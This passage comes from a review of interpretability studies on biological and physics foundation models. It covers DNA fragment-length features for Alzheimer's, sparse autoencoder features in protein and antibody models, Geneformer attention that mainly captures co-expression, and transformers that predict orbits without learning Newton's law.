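If the result holds up, it will be a new link between known concepts. Biologists have long understood that fragment length reflects how DNA in a cell winds around clusters of proteins called nucleosomes, which protect it when enzymes cut it up. *Cell-free placental DNA* explains that most fragments in a pregnant woman's blood are about 166 letters long, which is the 147 letters around a nucleosome plus a linker of about 20. Fragments from the placenta tend to be shorter, with a peak at 143. *The Length and Distribution of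 Plasma Cell-Free DNA Fragments in Stroke Patients* treats the relationship between fragment lengths and several diseases as established, and cancer researchers already use fragment lengths for early detection. According to Goodfire, nobody had systematically applied them to Alzheimer's.

The last layer of Pleiades also reflects this biology. When the researchers projected its vectors into three dimensions, fragments of increasing length lay along a U-shaped curve, with special points near 147 and 167 letters. Goodfire calls 167 a point of minimum curvature in one passage and a peak in another, so the details of the geometry are uncertain. The researchers based some of the length thresholds for the 2,478 measures on this curve.

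Reading Pleiades' last layer helped the researchers decide which of many known properties to test first, a use that Goodfire calls hypothesis triage. The study did not uncover a fact about Alzheimer's hidden in a large model. The last layer held fragment lengths, which anyone with the sequencing data can find by counting letters, and the classifier learned their connection to Alzheimer's from 81 labelled people.

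It is hard to say how much Pleiades helped. The final comparison of length, methylation and cell type used only simple measurements, so a team without Pleiades could have run most of it and reached the same result. But no one had done so, and a laboratory can't test every property that might matter. To measure the benefit, two teams could search for markers of the same several diseases, one with access to a model's representations and one without, and researchers could compare how many of each team's proposed markers are confirmed in new patients.

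### Protein models and missing labels

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to predict amino acids from the rest of the chain. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) studies a small version of ESM-2 with 8 million parameters and six layers.

Simon and Zou trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer and took most of their published examples from layer 4. Each autoencoder expanded its layer's vector of 320 numbers into 10,240 features.

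To interpret the features, they compared them with Swiss-Prot, a database of proteins with expert-reviewed labels for parts such as binding sites. They scored each match by F1, which combines precision and recall, the two measures that Lin and colleagues used for Leela's features:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

When Simon and Zou calculated recall, they counted a protein region as detected if a feature responded anywhere inside it. One feature responds to just two amino acids in a type of region that is hundreds of amino acids long. Its recall was 1 by this method, but would have been 0.011 if every amino acid were counted separately. The method is reasonable for features that pick out one detail of a large region, but it also makes matches easier to get.

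Up to 2,548 features per layer had an F1 above 0.5 for some Swiss-Prot concept, compared with at most 46 individual neurons. When the researchers shuffled the weights of ESM-2 and repeated the procedure, hundreds of features still responded to particular amino acids, but none matched a more complex biological concept, so the matches to complex concepts depend on what ESM-2 learned.

Sometimes a feature responded strongly to a protein that lacked the expected label. Simon and Zou followed up three cases.

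| What the feature responds to | Suggested missing label | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| one position in a Nudix box, a short recurring pattern | a Nudix box in another protein | another database, InterPro, lists one |
| part of a peptidase S1 region, found in enzymes that cut proteins | the same region in another protein | other databases list it |
| positions beside the binding sites of certain sugar-transferring enzymes | binding sites for a sugar compound and magnesium | none yet |

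The two confirmed predictions show that researchers can use features to find gaps in a database. The predictions weren't new to humans, because people had already recorded the confirming information elsewhere. The third suggestion could be new, but it needs a laboratory experiment to test it.

Fewer than 20% of the features in any layer matched a Swiss-Prot label. The rest might include unknown biology, but the labels are incomplete. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that a leading database of short functional patterns contained only about 350 in 2025. Simon and Zou had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe 1,200 features and then predict from its descriptions how strongly other proteins would activate them. The typical correlation between the predicted and real values was 0.72. But Claude also received database information about those proteins, so the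 result doesn't show that the descriptions captured anything unfamiliar.

*Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* reports similar results for nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. Features associated with heat resistance responded to amino acids that biologists already knew to be stabilising, and to others that nobody had characterised. The uncharacterised amino acids may also be stabilising, which would be new knowledge. Researchers could test this by replacing them and measuring whether the nanobody becomes less stable.

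Some protein features also affect the model's output. Collagen has the amino acid glycine at every third position, and Simon and Zou found features that respond to this pattern. When they strengthened these features at one glycine, ESM-2 gave glycine a higher probability three positions later. Features that respond to glycine in general had no such effect at a distance.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (Haque, Turnbull and colleagues, 2025) examines the final layers of three models that generate antibodies. In the main model studied, p-IgGen, which has 17 million parameters, a classifier using features from a sparse autoencoder identified an antibody's binding regions with 99% accuracy. It also recognised which of six genes a certain segment came from. But strengthening a feature that closely matched a concept didn't reliably make the model produce that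 concept. A different type of autoencoder, which learns its features in order of importance, gave better control but less interpretable features.

### Single-cell models and co-expression

Genes can switch one another on and off. Researchers hoped to learn which genes regulate which from models such as scGPT and Geneformer, which are trained on measurements of gene activity in millions of individual cells. If a model's attention links gene A strongly to gene B, A may regulate B, or the two may only tend to be active in the same cells, which biologists call co-expression. That could happen because a third gene controls both.

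*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) tested this with data from an experiment that turned down 2,024 genes, one at a time, in a line of human cancer cells. For each of 280 of those genes, Kendiukhov ranked the other genes by how strongly Geneformer's attention linked them to that gene, and checked whether the genes whose activity changed in the experiment ranked near the top. The attention weights came from layer 13 of 18 (counting from 0), which Kendiukhov had chosen beforehand using different data.

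The AUROC was 0.704. Ranking the genes by their correlation with the target gene, calculated from 2,000 untreated cells, gave 0.703. Ranking them by how much their activity varies from cell to cell gave 0.881. This last ranking is the same whichever gene the experiment turns down, so it contains no information about which gene regulates which. It probably scores higher because genes with variable activity are more likely to show a change.

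Kendiukhov tested whether attention adds anything to such simple statistics. A classifier trained on each gene's average activity, its variability and how often it went undetected got an AUROC of 0.895, and adding the attention scores changed this by −0.0004. In a second type of cell, from the retina, attention predicted the changes better than correlation did (0.75 against 0.66), but adding it to the simple statistics again made practically no difference.

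Kendiukhov also removed attention heads from Geneformer. Removing the 50 heads that best matched known regulatory links lowered the AUROC only from 0.704 to 0.701, while removing 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697. This may be weaker evidence than it seems that the "regulatory" heads don't matter, because the test may have missed the effect of removing late heads. The AUROC before any removal was the same as for attention at layer 13. If the scores in this test also came from layer 13, removing later parts of the network couldn't have affected them, and removing all the heads in layer 14 indeed changed nothing. The heads that best match known regulation tend to be in late layers, whereas random heads come from all layers, so the difference between the two results may be due more to the heads' location than to their function.

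The late layers do contain some regulatory information. Attention matched known physical interactions between proteins best in early layers and known regulatory links best in late layers, with an AUROC of 0.75 at layer 15. But these matches didn't help predict what happens when someone intervenes on a gene. Kendiukhov limits the conclusion to the components tested, because the residual stream may contain information about regulation that attention weights don't show.

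The result doesn't necessarily apply to all biological models either. *From conservation scores to language models*, a review, reports that in some attention heads of protein models, up to 63% of the strong links connect amino acids that are close together in the folded protein, compared with 1.3% by chance. It adds the same caution that a match doesn't prove the model relies on the structure. Posner and colleagues cite another study in which single-cell models failed to beat simpler methods at predicting the effects of interventions. No method of reading the models' layers could fix this, because the problem is with their predictions.

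### Predicting orbits without Newton's laws

Physics offers a cleaner test because the laws are known. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. The model received the planets' positions at regular intervals and predicted the next ones almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999.

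Vafa and colleagues tested whether the transformer had learned Newton's mechanics by looking at how it generalised from a small amount of new training. In Newton's theory, a system's state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of its bodies, which determine what happens next. The researchers made up 100 small tasks whose outputs depended only on the state, and trained a copy of the model on each. A model that works with the state should make similar predictions for two nearly identical states on all these tasks. The transformer often made different predictions for similar states and similar predictions for very different states.

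This method, called an inductive bias probe, trains the model further instead of reading a layer as a probe usually does. It therefore shows how the whole model adapts, but not what its last layer contains.

In a more direct test, the researchers trained the model to output the gravitational force on a planet, which follows

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $G$ is a constant, $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun, and $r$ is the distance between them. They supplied the correct force at 1% of the points on the orbits in our solar system, and the model's predictions for the remaining points were poor.

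The researchers then repeated the exercise with thousands of simulated systems and applied symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, to the model's answers. It produced a different formula for each of five samples of systems, and none was Newton's law. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't include the distance. They also tested a simple method that received the true state and predicted each force from the two most similar known cases. From its predictions, symbolic regression recovered Newton's law every time.

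The simple method had an advantage because the transformer was given only paths. A planet's acceleration is $Gm_2/r^2$, which doesn't depend on its own mass, so nobody can work out the mass of a light planet from its path. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by including two correct forces from each test system in the training data, which left only the effect of distance to work out. In the test on our solar system, they rescaled the forces so that the planet's mass didn't matter, and the transformer still did badly.

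They found something similar in models trained on the board game Othello. These models almost always chose legal moves. When the researchers trained one to reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong, but the legal moves on its incorrect board frequently matched those on the real one. The model had apparently kept enough information to predict the next move, which was all its original training required.

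### Kepler or Newton

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why the orbit model failed. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. Neighbouring intervals started training with unrelated vectors, so the model had to learn from data that they were close together, and it learned this only roughly. A linear map from the token vectors to the true coordinates had an $R^2$ of 0.86. This imprecision makes it hard to calculate distances, let alone forces.

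Liu and colleagues therefore fed the coordinates in as ordinary numbers. They also added noise to the training inputs, so that small errors wouldn't build up when the model predicted many steps ahead. Their simplified data had one planet per system and the same sun throughout. The remaining question was how many past positions the model should see. In Newton's mechanics, two are enough if the time step $\Delta t$ is short:

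$$\mathbf r_{t+1} \approx 2\,\mathbf r_t - \mathbf r_{t-1} + \mathbf a_t\,\Delta t^2,$$

where $\mathbf r_t$ is the position at step $t$ and $\mathbf a_t$ is the acceleration due to gravity.

When the model received only two past positions, linear probes recovered the force from its representations with an $R^2$ of about 0.999, but the shape of the orbit with only about 0.9. With 100 positions, probes recovered the shape with an $R^2$ of 0.998 and the force with 0.9. The model given 100 positions seems to fit an ellipse to them and continue it. It also made better predictions, because a fit to many points is less sensitive to noise. The two-position model represented the force better despite its less accurate predictions, so predictive accuracy doesn't reveal which of the two descriptions a model has learned.

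These probes show only what is decodable, and the figures above are the best from any layer, so they don't show how well the last layer represents the force. The formula above also gives a reason for caution. It can be rearranged to

$$\mathbf a_t \approx \frac{\mathbf r_{t+1} - 2\,\mathbf r_t + \mathbf r_{t-1}}{\Delta t^2}.$$

If a representation linearly encodes the planet's last two positions and its predicted next one, a linear probe can approximate the force by taking a weighted sum of them, even if the model never calculated a force. A stronger test would be to change the force direction in the representation and check whether the planet's predicted path bends accordingly.

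The experiment supports the argument by Posner and colleagues that researchers should encourage explanatory structure during training instead of hoping to extract it afterwards. But an astronomer in 1600 who found the ellipses in the representations of the model with the long history would still have learned a true and useful fact about planets that no one had yet published, though not why it holds. Finding the ellipses would have been difficult. Liu and colleagues found them by training probes on the properties of ellipses, a method that they acknowledge requires researchers to know in advance what to look for.
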